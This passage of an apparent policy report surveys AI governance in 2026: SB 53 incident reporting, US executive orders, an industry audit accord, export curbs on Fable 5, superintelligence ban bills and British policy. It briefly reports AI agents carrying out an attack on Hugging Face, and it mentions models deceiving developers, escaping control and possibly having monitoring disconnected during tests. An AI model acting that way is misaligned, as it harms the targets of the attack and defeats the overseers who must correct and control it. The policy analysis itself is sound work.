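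The companies' choices differ, as METR's comparison from December 2025 shows. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Anthropic's if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds both to make or obtain a biological weapon and to deploy it. A model that helped someone grow a pathogen but not spread it might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Three of the 12 companies had no capability thresholds. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's also covered loss of control. An official can use SB 53 to check whether each company keeps its own promises, but not to compare how dangerous their models are.

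Incident reporting has a different weakness, which is that a company can report only what it has noticed. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. Under California's SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. It is also debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face counts as a critical incident under the law. Most of the law's categories require death or injury, and the best fit is a category for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

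SB 53 defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far below millions of deaths, but a biased hiring tool would still not meet it. The EU rules cover more present harms, since a "serious incident" can include a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws. Some companies go beyond California's requirements. Nvidia's framework, for example, lists large-scale unlawful discrimination among its risks.

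The industry objects to the American laws mainly because each state may write its own. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them.

### Early access from Biden to Trump

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further than public disclosure by requiring companies to report to the federal government while they were still building a model. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Under his own order of June 2026, the government asks for access to finished models instead.

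| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Abandoned draft, May 2026 | Trump's order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 calculations | A classified test of cyber capability | A classified test of cyber capability |
| Duty | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | None; companies could give access up to 90 days before release | None; companies can give access for up to 30 days |
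| Enforcement | The Defense Production Act | None | None |

Biden's order described dangerous capabilities, including helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and evading human control through deception. But officials had no agreed way to measure these in 2023, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. The companies ran the tests themselves, and the government gained no power to stop a release. Many Republicans objected that Biden was stretching a 1950 law meant for defence supplies. Revoking the order, which was much easier than undoing a statute would have been, removed its measures against present harms along with the reporting rule.

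*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) shows that the May draft was very mild. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the National Security Agency (NSA) would lead the classified testing that set the threshold. One clause ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this did not satisfy Sacks.

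Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that the draft had drawbacks. A company that took part would release its models later than one that did not, and officials who chose "trusted partners" for early access could favour some firms over others. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at once with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window. This is a decent argument for the shorter period.

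They reply to Sacks that abandoning the order would not keep the government out. Officials would still get access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case, and a serious cyberattack would then push the White House into hasty and much broader action.

Commentators disagreed about how much the June order changed. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) called it a "fundamental shift", while CSIS doubted that it would change developers' behavior, since the biggest already had agreements with CAISI. CSIS is more persuasive about the companies, but the order matters more inside the government because it brings in agencies with classified knowledge of cyberattacks. It also gives Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, a part in deciding which models are covered, which CSIS saw as favoring political over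 technical expertise.

Those agencies may struggle to do the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that CISA, which shares responsibility for the tests with the Treasury and the NSA, had lost a third of its staff. It also asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the testers and the developer disagree about a fix. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

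Under the order, officials learn more about one kind of danger. The government writes and classifies the definition of dangerous capability that the order requires, so officials avoid a public argument about the threshold. Allies may have to wait for access. Axios's source had asked whether the 90-day window would stop companies from sharing a model with friendly governments that wanted to run their own tests. The June order shortened the window but still gave the American government access first.

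### The accord and its auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House announced the deadline on 3 December to implement an accord the companies had signed with Trump on 29 September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

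Companies take on these duties by signing, and no law punishes a company that fails to meet them. The White House could still embarrass that company or use other powers against it.

The auditors are supposed to be in place a month before there are standards to audit against. Until then, they can check whether a company follows its own rules. That requires little technical knowledge from the government, which makes the accord attractive to a White House with few testers of its own. But to judge whether a company's rules are strict enough, an auditor needs either a common standard or the confidence to contradict the client paying for the audit. Anthropic and OpenAI had let independent evaluators in before December, so the accord may change more at the other four companies.

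The accord could help with present harms if the January standards cover them. An auditor already examining how a company records complaints and incidents could also look at fraud and discrimination with little extra work.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order, the Commerce Department used its power over exports of sensitive technology to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The classified testing process did not exist yet, so officials could not have used it to check the tip.

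This was the only one of these measures to take a frontier model out of use, and it did so within hours. It shows that a government can act quickly on very little knowledge if it already has the legal power. It is much harder to judge whether the government acted wisely. Officials published no threshold, so other developers could not learn what to avoid. Outsiders also could not tell whether the loophole was serious enough to justify cutting off hospitals and banks that used the models for defence.

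Secrecy also invited suspicion. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration denied that the dispute had anything to do with what happened in June, but the denial would have been easier to believe if there had been a published standard.

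Nationality is also a poor guide to how dangerous a user is. The order allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a foreign researcher living in California from doing so. And it did nothing about loss of control, since a model could escape its developer's control even if it had no foreign users.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September and presented the bill three weeks later. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced another bill in Britain on 8 September. Both bills would make it a crime to build superintelligence, so both have to define it.

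In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar give two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The first covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court could test whether a system meets the first definition, but it is so broad that a prosecutor might argue that models already on sale qualify, depending on which people and tasks are used for comparison. The second describes the danger better, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower humanity.

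The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The pause would work even if officials didn't understand the models, and it would give them time to learn. The later approvals would require reliable capability tests, which no government has yet.

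Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, wants an AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but opposes the Sanders-Casar bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls a permanent ban by one country too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He thinks the bill's drafters underestimate how hard it is to measure AI against people and neglect current risks. He prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This is close to the drug-approval rule that Kevin Hassett suggested in May. Under such a rule, uncertainty about whether a system can be controlled would delay its development rather than its regulation, though someone would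 still have to define high assurance.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, and its authors tried to solve the problem of definition differently. In ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a superintelligence is a system that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Since nobody could wait for a system to prove this, the draft also restricts four "precursor skills":

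- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money and resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

The law would presume a substantial risk if a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, and a developer who recklessly ignored that risk could go to prison for life. AI's cyber skills are improving so fast that almost every new frontier model might trigger the presumption. ControlAI would probably see this as the point of the bill, but a model that is better at breaking into systems can also be better at helping defenders find flaws.

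The draft would also make automated AI research an offence unless a person has approved the goals and methods before each important stage. This clause targets recursive self-improvement. Another would require suppliers of computing power to record who uses it and for what. Inspectors could check compliance with both from company records, without measuring what a model can do. These provisions require much less agreement about dangerous capabilities than the bill's central ban does.

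Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill has little chance of becoming law without government support, because private members' bills rarely get enough parliamentary time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

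### Why the British government refused

The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach. It gave fuller reasons in several statements, some from before Burnham took office. For example, in a House of Lords exchange in January, recorded in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), it said that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had made a similar point in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but added that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

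Another reason is that Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Most frontier developers are based abroad, so a British ban alone would stop little of the world's frontier research and might drive away the part that happens in London. However, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower action against national security risks.

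These are good reasons to reject a ban on something nobody can define, but they do little to justify having no AI law at all. California's SB 53 requires incident reports without defining superintelligence, and no developer left the state over the paperwork. Parliament could do the same. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie recalls that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie thinks the promise rested on hypothetical capabilities then, but that models are now powerful enough to justify it. The Tony Blair Institute suggests leaving thresholds out of the law and having a well-funded authority set and revise them, which would let Parliament act before experts agree.

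Disagreement among ministers may explain some of the delay. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, writes that the government could not settle how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes to turn his four guardrails into an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that have no testers.

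The Compact has no text yet, so it has no trigger or penalties. Governments would need to know much more to apply some of its guardrails than others. Countries could agree that developers must report incidents quickly, and could send in independent experts, without first settling what counts as a dangerous capability. Burnham told the committee that those experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript published by Byrne. The guardrail that "AI does what we want" is harder to turn into a rule, given AISI's doubts about today's safety techniques. Keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors would also help against fraud and other present harms, if governments could agree on who the bad actors are.

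Byrne asked whether companies would go along with the principles, given how much Anthropic had recently redacted from METR's study. Burnham replied that the laboratories themselves had been calling for intervention, using Trump's word "guardrails" to describe it, but did not commit any company to showing anyone the redacted pages.

American reservations and Chinese ambitions are both obstacles to an international agreement, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report. The title refers to a "coalition of the willing", a phrase that the MPs and peers who backed Sobel's bill had also used. Willing countries could share tests and refuse to buy models from companies that hide incidents. But companies build nearly all frontier models in the United States and China, which such a coalition might not include. Bringing both countries in may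 require an agreement as vague as the Bletchley Declaration.

Governments also have little time before the Manchester summit in November 2027, although Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling in under five months, it will more than quadruple before the summit.

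### What the new Congress might do

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Transformer judged after the midterms that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need the signature of Trump, who opposes robust regulation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so Democrats will probably have to win over some Republicans to send him a bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

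The ban on superintelligence still looks unlikely to pass. Fortune considered its chances poor in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, and the change of majority removes only one obstacle. The safety bill that Amy Klobuchar was preparing with Ted Cruz and John Thune is more likely to pass because it already has Republican support. One possible deal would give the White House the federal law it has wanted since 2025, which would override the states' AI laws, in exchange for binding reports and outside audits. How much advocates of precaution would give up in such a deal would depend on whether the federal duties were at least as strict as California's.

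Congress can also investigate without passing a law. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A committee could demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted, or ask OpenAI under oath whether it had disconnected monitoring systems during tests. The president cannot veto a subpoena, but companies can fight one in court. Members of Congress would also need expert staff to understand what they received.

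States are acting in the meantime. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.
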